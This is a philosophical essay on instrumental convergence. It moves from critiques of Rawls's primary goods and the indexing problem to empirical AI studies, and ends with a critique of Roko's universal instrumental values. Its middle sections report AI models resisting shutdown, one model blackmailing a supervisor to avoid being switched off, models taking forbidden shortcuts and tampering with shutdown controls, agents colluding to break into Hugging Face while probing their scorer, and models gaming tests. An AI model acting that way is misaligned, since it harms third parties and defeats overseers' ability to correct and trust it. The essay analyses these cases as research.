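Some critics objected that Rawls's list of primary goods favored some goals over others. In 1973 Adina Schwartz gave the example of a socialist who finds the good life in meaningful work and close ties to a community, and who thinks that wealth beyond a modest level interferes with it. Thomas Nagel, reviewing Rawls's book in the same year, argued that primary goods are not equally useful for all ideas of the good. They are much more useful to people who want to pursue their own plans with as little interference as possible than to people who think that a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society.

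Allan Gibbard, then a graduate student of Rawls's, made a similar objection after teaching in Ghana for two years. In an interview (*Allan Gibbard*, Adler and Weymark 2021), he recalls that he had grown up in an academic family that valued a free and inquiring mind above all, but found that people in Ghana raised their children to be well behaved and obedient. He isn't sure how the people he met saw their own lives, but he doubted that everyone, like the people behind Rawls's veil, cares most about being free to form and revise their plans.

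In *Fairness to Goodness* (1975), Rawls replied to his critics that principles of justice should be fair to people but need not help every idea of the good equally. He also denied that the list suits only individualists, since a monastery or a commune also needs legal freedom and material resources, and people in a free society can found one. In later work he added that any society will make some ways of life harder to sustain, and that this alone doesn't make it unjust.

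The earlier reply, that nobody has to accept wealth, deals with the monk but not with Nagel's case. Behind the veil, people choose institutions that give primary goods to everybody. Suppose someone wants to live in a town where nobody works on the Sabbath. His neighbors' liberty to open their shops may ruin his plan, and he can't fix this by declining his own share of liberty. A good can therefore be useful to nearly everyone who has it and still hinder some people's goals when everyone gets more of it. Rawls can say that the man has no just claim on his neighbors' Saturdays, and that may well be right, but it is a moral argument and doesn't show that the arrangement serves the man's goal.

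### The same goods in different hands

Amartya Sen objected in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that Rawls looks at the goods people have and ignores what the goods do for them. Someone who can't walk may need a much larger income than a healthy person to get around town. Sen proposed comparing people's capabilities instead, meaning what they are able to do and be.

Arrow raised a similar problem in 1973 with a hemophiliac who needs about $4,000 worth of treatment a year to be roughly as safe from bleeding as other people. If he and a healthy neighbor each have $20,000, the hemophiliac has $16,000 left after treatment. Rawls could add health to the list, but then somebody would have to decide how much money a given amount of health is worth.

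Rawls answered that his theory begins with the simpler case of citizens whose abilities all fall within a normal range, enough to take part in social life over a lifetime. Legislators can deal with illness and accidents later, when they know how common these are and what treatment costs. He also thought the measure was more flexible than Sen allowed. It counts what people can expect over a lifetime, including medical care, so two citizens with the same share may receive very different amounts of treatment. This answer works fairly well for temporary illness, which anybody might get, but it is less convincing for people with severe lifelong disabilities, whom the simpler case leaves out.

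The objection also applies to other lists of useful means. Two agents with the same goal can gain different amounts from the same resource. A library, for example, is worth more to someone who can read. To tell how much a resource would help an agent, we therefore need to know its abilities as well as its goal.

### Weighing one good against another

Sen's proposal leaves open how to combine capabilities when people have more of one and less of another. Rawls faces the same difficulty with primary goods. Wolff (2022) explains in *The Indexing Problem* that one arrangement is clearly better than another if it promises at least as much of every primary good and more of at least one. If it promises more opportunity but less wealth, people behind the veil need an index, a single number that combines the goods.

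Rawls tried to limit how much weighting is needed. In his theory, everyone has the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so only authority, income and wealth need weights. We need exact weights only for the worst-off group, as long as we are sure that the others are better off, which is often easy to see because they have more of all three. To set those weights, he suggested asking which combination of these goods it would be rational for a representative member of the group to prefer. He conceded that this relies on intuitive estimates.

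An example shows why the estimates matter. Tessa wants to build a large telescope, so she gives income twice the weight of opportunity. Rita wants to try many kinds of work, so she does the reverse. Income is in thousands of dollars a year, and opportunity is the number of careers open to them.

| | Income | Careers | Tessa: 2 × income + careers | Rita: income + 2 × careers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
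| Bundle A | 40 | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Bundle B | 20 | 30 | 70 | 80 |

Both women always want more income and more careers, yet Tessa prefers A and Rita prefers B.

Under equal weights, the ranking depends on the unit used for income. If we count income in thousands of dollars, each bundle totals 50, so they tie. If we count the same income in tens of thousands, A scores 4 + 10 = 14 and B scores 2 + 30 = 32. There is no natural unit in which a dollar and a career count equally, so choosing equal weights still means deciding how much each is worth.

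The same thing happens with any two bundles that each contain more of one good. Suppose that one bundle has x more income and y fewer careers than another, and that a person gives a fraction w of the total weight to income and the rest to careers. That person prefers the bundle with more income if

w × x > (1 − w) × y, or in other words w > y/(x + y)

This threshold is 20/40, or one half, for bundles A and B, and it always lies between 0 and 1. So whatever the two bundles are, some possible people who want more of both goods will choose the first, and others will choose the second.

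Markets can settle some of these disagreements. If people could buy and sell careers at a fixed price, everyone would prefer whichever bundle was worth more, since they could sell it, buy the other and have money left over. This is one reason money looks so much like a universal means. But people can't sell many of the goods on Rawls's list, such as the right to vote or a fair chance at becoming a judge.

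### Whose weights

Arrow argued that weighing several primary goods against each other is in principle as hard as comparing two people's happiness, which was the problem the list was meant to avoid. Richard Arneson turned this into a dilemma in 1990, and Fleurbaey sets it out in *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (2006). If we use the same weights for everyone, we judge some people's lives by a standard they don't share. For example, if most of the worst-off group resemble Rita and we use her weights, we would have to tell Tessa she is better off with B, although she would rather have A. If we use each person's own preferences instead, Rawls seems to be back to measuring how satisfied people are.

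Rawls called the choice of an index "a moral and practical problem", and he didn't think economists could solve it by finding a more accurate measure. This answer is reasonable for designing a just society, because citizens can debate the weights and vote on them, but it doesn't help predict what an agent will choose, since the agent will use its own weights.

Sen suggested that we could get quite far by keeping only the comparisons on which all the acceptable weightings agree. Suppose bundle C has an income of 20 and 15 careers. Tessa scores it at 55 and Rita at 50, so both prefer A, even though C offers more careers than A. Anyone who gives income more than a fifth of the total weight will agree with them. But this agreement depends on ruling out people who care about almost nothing except careers. Rawls accepted that some such assumption was necessary. In *Political Liberalism* (1993)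 he supposed that all citizens need roughly the same kinds of primary goods for their plans, and wrote that otherwise "the index problem is known to be insoluble".

### Having more of everything

We might hope to keep at least one comparison whatever people's weights are, which is that somebody with more of every good is better off than somebody with less. Fleurbaey proves that even this can conflict with respecting people's preferences. We can see the conflict by giving Tessa and Rita slightly different bundles:

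1. Tessa with an income of 21 and 31 careers has more of both goods than Rita with 20 and 30, so Tessa is better off.
2. Rita prefers 20 and 30 to 40 and 10, so she is better off with 20 and 30.
3. Rita with 40 and 10 has more of both goods than Tessa with 39 and 9, so Rita is better off.
4. Tessa prefers 39 and 9 to 21 and 31, so she is better off with 39 and 9.

Together, these steps imply that Tessa with 21 and 31 is better off than Tessa with 21 and 31, which is impossible. The second and fourth steps only respect each woman's view of her own life, so anyone who keeps them must give up the idea that having more of everything always makes one person better off than another. Fleurbaey proves that the two principles are compatible only if everyone ranks all the bundles in question in the same way, assuming that the set of bundles isn't just a few scattered points. He also shows that the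 same conflict arises when people have sets of options instead of fixed bundles.

Gibbard had found a related conflict in 1979. Fleurbaey reports that Gibbard and several later writers considered the principle that transferring goods from someone who has more of everything to someone who has less is an improvement, provided that the giver still has more of everything afterwards. This can conflict with the Pareto principle, which says that a change is an improvement if everyone prefers it. Gibbard's *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* concludes that Rawls gives no adequate directions for building an index, and proposes a version of the difference principle without one. This version uses a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, which can leave some pairs of prospects unranked.

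Fleurbaey prefers to keep a complete ranking and apply the idea of "more of everything" only to bundles that mix the goods in one fixed proportion. We choose a reference mix, such as one career for every $1,000 of income, and ask how much of it a person would consider as good as what she has. By her own weights, Tessa is as well off with bundle A as she would be with $30,000 and 30 careers. By hers, Rita is as well off with bundle B as she would be with about $26,700 and 26.7 careers. Tessa is therefore better off by this measure. The method respects both women's preferences and never compares their happiness, so it escapes Arneson's dilemma.

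But the result depends on the reference mix. If we choose one career for every $3,000 instead, Tessa's bundle is worth about 12.9 careers with the matching income and Rita's is worth 16, so now Rita is better off. Fleurbaey thinks principles of fairness should guide the choice of mix, for example by using an equal share of all the resources available. That may be the right way to settle a question of justice, but it again requires a moral judgment that the list doesn't supply.

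The circle involving Tessa and Rita arises only when we compare different people, so it doesn't affect the prediction that each of them will take more of both goods if offered. But it is a problem for the claim that one agent is better placed than another merely because it has more of every useful means.

### When one good outranks the rest

Economists also asked which indexes Rawls's argument allows, meaning which ways of combining several primary goods into a single ranking. Charles Plott published an impossibility result for the theory in his paper *Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1978). Ten years later Douglas Blair found that only very simple and unattractive indexes are consistent with Rawls's analysis, and that these give the goods radically different importance.

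An argument simpler than Blair's shows how an index can become so lopsided. Suppose we can tell who has more wealth and who has more opportunity, but not how much more. Suppose also that the index ranks every pair of people, never ranks people in a circle, and places anyone with more of both goods above someone with less of both. Finally, suppose a banker has more wealth than a teacher, but the teacher has more opportunity.

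Because the index doesn't take account of the size of differences, the same good must decide every conflict between wealth and opportunity. If the index ranks the banker above the teacher, it must rank the wealthier person higher in every such conflict, and if it ranks the teacher higher, it must always rank the person with more opportunity higher. It can't rank them equal either. Imagine a second banker with slightly more of both goods than the first, but still less opportunity than the teacher. The index would have to rank the second banker equal to the teacher too, and therefore equal to the first banker, who has less of both goods.

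Rawls accepts a priority of this kind for liberty. He thinks people wouldn't give up any basic liberty for more money once their society has reached a certain level of wealth. Arrow points out that this is an empirical judgment about what people want, and leaves readers to decide how far to rely on it. The same rule seems much less plausible for income and authority, since few people would take a slightly more senior job no matter how much income they lost. We can avoid the rule by measuring how much of each good people have, but then we again need weights to determine how much of one good makes up for a loss of the other.

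### Trade-offs between other means

Lists such as Bostrom's have the same gap. Suppose a machine can take a safe route, which gives it a 90% chance of surviving with 16 units of energy, or a risky route, which gives it a 50% chance of surviving with 36 units. It achieves nothing if it doesn't survive. One machine produces something in proportion to its energy, so its expected utilities are

safe route: 0.9 × 16 = 14.4

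risky route: 0.5 × 36 = 18

A second machine gets less and less from each extra unit, and its utility is the square root of its energy:

safe route: 0.9 × √16 = 3.6

risky route: 0.5 × √36 = 3

Each machine would always accept more energy or a better chance of survival if it had to give up nothing in return. But the first takes the risky route and the second takes the safe one.

Tarsney's proof that no complete ranking of positions is convergent relies on uncertain outcomes, but Tessa and Rita disagree even though both know exactly what they will get. We can predict a choice from the list alone only when one option is at least as good on every item, and this becomes less common as the list grows. Suppose two options differ on every item, and each is equally likely to be better on any item, independently of the others. One option will then be better on both items of a two-item list half the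 time, but on all five items of Bostrom's list only one time in 16. Clear cases should be more common in practice because the items often go together, as when a rich agent can buy both knowledge and protection. In the remaining cases, we need to know how much of one item the agent would give up for another, and that depends on its final goal.

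## What AI systems given different goals have done

The agents in these arguments have mostly been imaginary, but researchers can now give an AI system a goal and record the means it uses. The systems are mainly large language models, which learn from a vast amount of text and then from rewards for completing tasks. Many can run programs and take a long series of steps without help.

### What a good test needs

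An experiment to test whether different goals lead to the same means should vary the goal, keep the situation the same and include some trials with no goal. For example, a model might be working on a computer that will switch off at noon unless the model postpones the shutdown. The experimenter could ask it to translate a novel, sort a long list of addresses or save electricity, or could give it no task.

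| Task | If it postpones as a means | If it postpones out of habit |
|---|---|---|
| Translate a novel | Often | Often |
| Sort addresses | Often | Often |
| Save electricity | Rarely | Often |
| None | Rarely | Often |

We can't tell from the first two tasks whether a system postpones as a means to its goal or out of habit, so we also need a task with a goal that postponing would hinder, and trials with no goal. Most of the experiments below lack at least one part of this design.

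### Scenarios on paper

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues asked whether models trained with reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Their benchmark, InstrumentalEval, consists of 76 written scenarios in six categories, including avoiding shutdown, self-replication and deception. Each scenario has its own background and task, so if a model tries to avoid shutdown in one scenario but not in another, we can't tell whether the goal or the situation made the difference.

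*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) used the same scenarios to measure how easily a sentence or two at the end of the prompt can change a model's answers. One ending told the model to put its objective first and preserve its ability to act, and the other told it to be transparent and accept being overridden. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed behavior such as avoiding shutdown. Hoscilowicz tested six language models from the Qwen3 family. "Base" versions have learned only from text, "Instruct" versions have also learned to follow instructions, and "Thinking" versions have learned to reason at length.

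| Model | Share of such answers when encouraged | Share when discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Small, Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| Small, Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| Small, Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| Large, Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| Large, Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| Large, Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The high figures are weak evidence that the models worked out for themselves what would be useful, because the first ending more or less stated it. Hoscilowicz reports no trials without either ending, so we don't know what the models would do by default. The larger Instruct model gave fewer such answers than the smaller one when discouraged, but the difference is about one scenario, and Hoscilowicz warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few percentage points. The large gaps do show that the tendency depends heavily on instructions, especially in models that have learned to follow them.

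### Shutdown in the middle of a math test

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI, ran the best-known shutdown experiment. Thorstad describes it as the most comprehensive study of its kind in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). The researchers asked 13 models to solve math problems and to run a command whenever they were ready for the next one. Partway through, they warned each model that running the command again would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

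OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the researchers told it that shutdown had priority over everything else.

A Google team ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter standard, under which a model complied only if it immediately asked for the next problem. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* gives the results of 1,000 trials for each version:

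| What the researchers told Gemini | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| It must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after submitting the answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over at least 500 trials each. The Google team concluded that it had been unclear which instruction took priority, and that the experiment provides little evidence of an innate "survival drive".

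That conclusion seems right, but the instrumental argument for self-preservation doesn't depend on such a drive. Stuart Russell's coffee robot has a reason to stay on only until it delivers the coffee, and the models likewise stopped resisting once they had handed in their answers. Clearer instructions also change the goal from "finish the problems" to "finish the problems unless told to stop", so a model that shuts down when told to has not failed at its goal.

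A reader of the Google post objected that the models were following the logic of instrumental convergence but gave more weight to explicit instructions. A co-author of the post distinguished "narrow" convergence, in which a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task, from a general tendency toward self-preservation, and saw evidence only of the narrow kind. The reader replied that general convergence is just the narrow kind repeated across many tasks. I think that is correct as a definition, but every model in these experiments had the same task, so the results can't show that the reasoning recurs with other goals.

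Thorstad adds that resisting shutdown did no serious harm here, that one task is a poor basis for general conclusions, and that most of the resistance to clear instructions came from one of the 13 models.

Thorstad also describes an experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, who gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to invented emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. In other versions, models sometimes resorted to blackmail because of the threat of replacement alone, which is harder to explain as an attempt to finish a task.

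### Shortcuts at work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes closer to a controlled test because it varied whether a means was useful. Ten models attempted seven routine jobs on simulated work computers. Each job had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the model had to keep an online service running despite a budget shortfall. It could reduce the service's costs and request more money, or take another team's credits without approval. In another, the model had to submit analyses before its machine shut down, and could tamper with the shutdown controls to gain time.

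Each job came in eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times. That makes 7 × 8 × 3 = 168 trials per model and 1,680 in all. The models took a shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. Four of the versions, with 210 trials each, are the most informative:

| Version | Trials with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
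| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

The last two versions differ only in whether the shortcut helped, so the fall from 17 to 1 is good evidence that usefulness, and not just availability, affects what models do. Blocking the official procedure had an even larger effect. Yet when nothing else would work, models still left the forbidden shortcut alone in 173 of 210 trials. With the budget shortfall, for instance, GPT-5.5 reported that it couldn't close the gap and stopped, while GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits. These results illustrate the distinction Gallow and Thorstad insist on between a means that would help an agent and a means the agent will pursue.

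Gemini 3 Flash took shortcuts in 17.3% of its trials and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7%, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models together. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. Even the Gemini models were easy to influence. In a small follow-up with the official procedure blocked, they took shortcuts in 13 of 18 trials, but in only 4 of 18 after a reminder of the policy. Giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck reduced shortcuts equally well.

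The seven jobs differ in their goals, but also in their settings and shortcuts, and three of the jobs produced 73 of the 86 cases. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues therefore say that usefulness for a task doesn't by itself establish convergence across final goals.

### Agents that wanted to know their scorer

In July 2026, a more powerful group of systems caused real damage. During a cybersecurity test, agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

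Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of flaws in the test. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. They could already produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any they had obtained improperly. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't included that check.

The agents were therefore seeking information for the usual reason, that it might let them choose a better plan. I. J. Good's theorem covers only free information. This information was expensive, but Hugging Face bore much of the expense. The case also shows that an agent's beliefs determine which means it pursues, since a mistake about the scorer made the information look far more valuable than it was.

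In a shorter post with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that some agents deliberately ended their own runs to gather information for the others. These agents chose information over self-preservation when the two conflicted, much like the dam campaigner who does best by giving all her money to an ally.

These 700 agents don't count as independent cases of different goals leading to the same means. Nearly all of them had the same goal, a passing score, although they were attacking different pieces of software. They also read one another's messages, and one agent assigned work to many of the others. An unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. Nobody ran a comparison group with solvable tasks or no task. The investigators had six days at OpenAI to examine a huge number of records covering about a week, so they had to leave much of the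 reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable.

### Newer models and suspected tests

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in the same month. According to its *Incident Report*, it ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 did so in nine of 43 runs (21%), which leaves one case among the other models' 79 runs. Models given the same challenge and the same goal therefore used quite different means.

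Newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. In separate tests, UK AISI found that two Anthropic models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that they would act differently outside a test.

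Models seem to suspect more often that they are being tested, and this often seems to change what they do. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's audit of the internal activity of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audited transcripts, the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. Cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how the model's behavior changes as a result, or even in which direction.

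A model that suspects it is being tested may behave unusually well because it expects somebody to check. It may also behave worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt, or because it takes the obstacle for a puzzle. In the Google experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro wondered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of the cases where it failed to comply with shutdown. When explicitly instructed to comply, it failed much less often, but the same thought appeared in 89% of those failures.

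Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise against dismissing bad behavior whenever a model says it thought the situation was simulated. They recreated the UK AISI challenge in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets weren't real. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. A model's stated belief that it is in a test may therefore be an excuse for what it was going to do anyway.

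### Reasoning, imitation, ambiguity and habit

If models adopt a means because they have worked out that it serves their goal, they should drop it when it stops being useful. The models did this with the permitted shortcuts. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues also looked at what the models wrote. In 83 of the 86 cases, the record supported the view that the model took the shortcut to complete the task. In 78 of those, the model explicitly linked the shortcut to the task, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first.

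However, what a model writes is imperfect evidence of why it acts, and this evidence may be getting less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected. The comparison between useful and useless shortcuts is more reliable because it depends only on what the models did.

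Ambiguous instructions explain much of the shutdown resistance. Making the policy on shortcuts vague also increased the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 trials to 14. But ambiguity can't explain all the shortcuts, because in 69 of the 83 supported cases the model had opened the policy or another document that stated the limits before it took the shortcut.

Imitation is harder to test. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that fight to survive. If a model were acting out such a story, a more dramatic scenario should change its behavior. Telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that a newer model would replace it made no difference, and neither critical stakes nor a threat to the model's existence increased the number of shortcuts. These results count against the simplest version of the explanation, at least in these settings. Imitation is a much more plausible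 explanation of the blackmail experiment, which involved a secret affair and a deadline.

A subtler kind of imitation would be almost impossible to distinguish from reasoning. People also cut corners when the official procedure fails, so a model imitating an ordinary employee would do the same. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues accept that role-play could be deeply rooted in a model's psychology and need no prompt to trigger it. Whether a model imitates or reasons may not matter much for predicting its behavior in familiar settings, but it matters in unfamiliar ones, where a reasoner could find a new means and an imitator would have nobody to copy.

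Training might also explain the Hugging Face attack. Some models learn in training to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Fortune (2026), reporting on OpenAI's account, describes the incident as an extended version of this. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the hardest 22%. UK AISI saw something similar on a smaller scale when a mistake made one of its cybersecurity tasks impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually went outside the institute's systems to try to reach those running the test.

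If the agents studied scorers out of habit whenever they got stuck, we should expect to see this mainly in tasks that resemble their training. In a task with no scorer, such as helping someone choose a birthday present, an agent that reasons from its goal would look for information useful to that task, such as what the person already owns. We can't distinguish between these explanations using this incident, because all the tasks had scorers. Both could be true, since training can reward a general practice of looking for useful means as well as particular tricks.

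I think reasoning about the task explains a real part of the behavior in the shortcut experiment, and unclear priorities explain most of the shutdown results. I think the Hugging Face attack probably came from both reasoning and habits from training.

### From tested goals to other goals

Suppose somebody ran the full experiment, with 20 goals in one fixed situation, and found that a model adopted the same means for all 20 but not when it had no goal. If the means suited only 86% of the goals from which the experimenter drew the sample, a perfect result would occur with probability

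0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

So we could be fairly confident that the means suits at least 86% of the goals. This would be strong evidence that it suits most goals of the kind the experimenter sampled. Researchers choose tasks that people might plausibly give to a machine, such as balancing a budget, and not goals such as shunning green buttons. That choice is sensible for predicting what commercial AI systems will do, but it tells us little about goals that nobody would assign.

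A goal in a prompt also isn't quite a final goal. The models in these experiments had already learned to follow instructions, avoid certain harms and score well, and they brought these aims to every task. Changing the prompt from "translate a novel" to "sort addresses" changes only a small part of what the model is trying to do. If the model uses the same means for both tasks, its earlier training could be the reason. A better test would be to train otherwise similar models to have different goals, then put them in the same situation without any instructions.

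No number of trials could establish that a means serves every possible goal. An experimenter can easily produce exceptions for staying switched on by asking a model to shut itself down when it has finished. When asked to, Gemini 2.5 Pro shut itself down in all 1,000 trials.

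## Whether universal means should become ends

Roko, the blogger who wrote about "universal instrumental values" in 2008, proposed that we should want means such as energy and knowledge for their own sake. We would find out what all, or nearly all, agents would pursue as means, and adopt those things as our final goals.

Roko was reacting to Yudkowsky's thought experiment about the Pebblesorters, an imaginary species that cares only about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. A heap is correct if the number of pebbles in it is prime, so they approve of a heap of 7 and scatter a heap of 8. Yudkowsky says that it is right to care about lives and happiness, and that sorting pebbles is pointless. Roko objected that this was relativism, because a Pebblesorter could say the same with the two sets of values swapped, and nothing in Yudkowsky's view would favor one claim over the other.

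He thought universal means would decide between competing sets of values. He described them as the one set of values an agent has to pursue first to achieve any other. Humans and Pebblesorters both need energy, but neither needs the other's goals. He therefore considered his values more objective than Yudkowsky's or those listed by the philosopher William Frankena, which include life, health, happiness, knowledge and wisdom.

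Roko describes certain means as necessary for every goal. This is a strong claim, and the mind that refuses to press the green button is enough to refute it for any particular act. Yudkowsky was willing to discuss a weaker version that covers only a large majority of minds. For example, most minds would probably press a button that supplied free energy. His main objections apply even to this version.

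### Driving with no destination

Nearly every intelligent agent has a use for travel. A person might drive to buy chocolate, attend a dinner party or collect parts for building more cars. Yudkowsky argues that if we should adopt widespread means as ends, we should drive around even when we have nowhere to go.

Keeping our old ends alongside the new one doesn't solve the problem. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to you, and you now also value each mile of driving at 1. Ignoring the time and fuel, your options are:

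- drive to a shop 2 miles away: 10 + 2 = 12
- drive to a shop 20 miles away: 10 + 20 = 30
- drive 40 miles in circles and buy nothing: 40

Yudkowsky calls this counting the same utility twice. The trip already gets credit for the chocolate, and making driving an end gives it credit again. People rarely make this mistake with their own plans. As *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes, they don't usually drive to the supermarket when they know the chocolate is gone. They get confused mainly when they discuss goals in the abstract.

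One reader answered that driving is worth doing for its own sake until it gets boring. Many people do value driving this way, but they do so because they enjoy it, and they would have just as much reason to enjoy it if nobody else drove.

A more serious defense appeals to competition, as Tyler did when he argued that straying from "god's utility function" is a weakness. If a civilization spends its resources on music and its rival spends everything on growth, the music lovers may lose both their music and their lives. Perhaps they should give up some of what they value to avoid losing the rest. But this is a reason to pursue security as a means. Suppose they have 100 units of resources, and whatever they don't spend on defense goes to music, which they can enjoy only if they survive:

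| Spent on defense | Chance of survival | Expected music |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 0.5 × 70 = 35 |
| 60 | 90% | 0.9 × 40 = 36 |
| 100 | 100% | 1 × 0 = 0 |

People who want music will spend 60. People whose final goal is security will spend all 100 and have no music to protect.

*An analogy that points at one way I think the instrumental/terminal goal distinction is confused*, a short post by Richard Ngo, questions whether agents neatly separate instrumental goals from terminal ones. Ngo suggests that Bostrom's picture tends to divide the future into a phase of gathering resources and a phase of converting them into whatever the agent values. Ngo proposes instead that agents also construct their values while they gather resources. This seems to happen to people. A woman who opens a shop for the income may come to care about her customers. But what she comes to care about depends on her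 and her shop, and it needn't be the income.

### Which means would qualify

Roko's list included creativity but not driving a car. Yudkowsky suspected that Roko had felt uncomfortable with including driving and then looked for a reason to reject it, rather than applying a rule he had written down beforehand. Yudkowsky calls this error anthropomorphic optimism, which here means expecting an impersonal standard to favor things that humans happen to like. Marcello's candidate, destroying all agents with different aims, would have made the list much less attractive.

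A rule written in advance would still have to specify how to group acts and how to weight minds. Suppose that four of ten minds get around by driving, three by sailing and three by flying, and that we adopt as an end anything at least two thirds of them do. Driving doesn't qualify, but travelling does, and so does travelling without flying, which seven of the ten do. If we count each driver three times, because people are three times as likely to build minds of that kind, drivers make up 12 of a weighted total of 18, and driving qualifies too.

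This isn't a problem for someone who only wants to predict what these minds will do, because any of the groupings leads to the prediction that they will move around. But someone choosing a final goal has to know which grouping to use, because walking satisfies the goal of traveling but not the goal of driving.

### Why care what is widespread?

Yudkowsky grants that once we fix the groups and the weights, the question of how many agents do something has a single right answer. In that sense Roko's standard is objective. But once we define health precisely, the question of how much health there is in a place also has a single right answer, so Frankena's list can be objective in the same way.

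The Pebblesorters' values can also be checked objectively. If one of them defends a heap of 91 pebbles, another can object that 91 is 13 × 7, and anyone can check the multiplication. Roko would naturally ask why it matters whether a heap is prime, but Yudkowsky complains that Roko never asked why it matters whether a means is widespread. A machine whose only goal is paperclips can agree that most agents find travel useful without seeing any reason to change its goal. Yudkowsky thinks humans find Roko's argument appealing because we tend to assume that a valid argument should persuade anyone.

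Roko replied that persuading every possible mind is the wrong test. No theory could pass it, because someone could write a program that answers "I disagree" to everything. He thought other criteria, rooted in reality, might still single out some systems of value, and he suggested calling these "objectively canonical" instead of right. Mathematicians call a choice canonical if it doesn't depend on anything arbitrary.

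Roko is right that a set of values could be special without persuading everybody, but being special doesn't give anyone a reason to adopt them. Prime numbers are special too, and that doesn't give Roko a reason to sort pebbles into prime-numbered heaps.

Roko's proposal also conflicts with goal preservation, which is on the usual lists of instrumental values. Omohundro and Bostrom both expect agents to protect their final goals. If nearly every agent has an instrumental reason to do so, then nearly every agent also has an instrumental reason to reject the proposal.

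Another reader tried to repair the proposal with a self-referential standard, under which something is moral if a large majority of the agents who accept the standard consider it moral. Those agents would have to defer to one another, so they should end up agreeing. But as the reader admitted, they could agree on anything. If a large majority thought torture was moral, it would be moral by this standard, and the agents would all keep believing it was.

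Phil Goetz argued that people look for an outside standard because we can't defend our values from within those same values. In his view, we can claim to be better than Pebblesorters only if the universe tends to produce creatures with fairly good values, while Pebblesorters come from a much larger set of merely imaginable creatures. Somebody asked him why it should matter what the universe tends to produce. The argument is also circular, because we need a standard of good values to tell whether the universe tends to produce them, and the only one we have is our own.

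### Rivals who want the same thing

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant repeats a joke about two kings fighting over Milan. Francis I of France supposedly declared that he wanted exactly what his brother Charles wanted. The kings had the same aim in one sense, but they were at war because each wanted Milan for himself.

A commenter named Carl made the same objection to Roko, who had suggested that a very large collection of agents might come to agree about the right thing to do. Carl imagined one agent that wants as much suffering as possible and another that wants as much pleasure as possible. Each wants power for agents that share its values, and may even prefer less power in total. Suppose the first has 3 units of power and the second has 5, and the stronger one gets its way. The first would welcome a disaster that left it with 2 units and its rival with 1, even though the total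 would fall from 8 to 3.

Roko answered that his wording had been ambiguous. He meant that a very large set of agents, "each considered in isolation", would arrive at the same idea of the right thing to do.

This answer is consistent, but it gives up most of what made the proposal attractive. "Power" could mean power for oneself or power for anyone. If every agent made its own power a final goal, they would be as divided as before, like the two kings. They would share an aim if they all valued power regardless of who had it, but most agents don't pursue that as a means, so Roko's rule gives them no reason to adopt it as a final goal.

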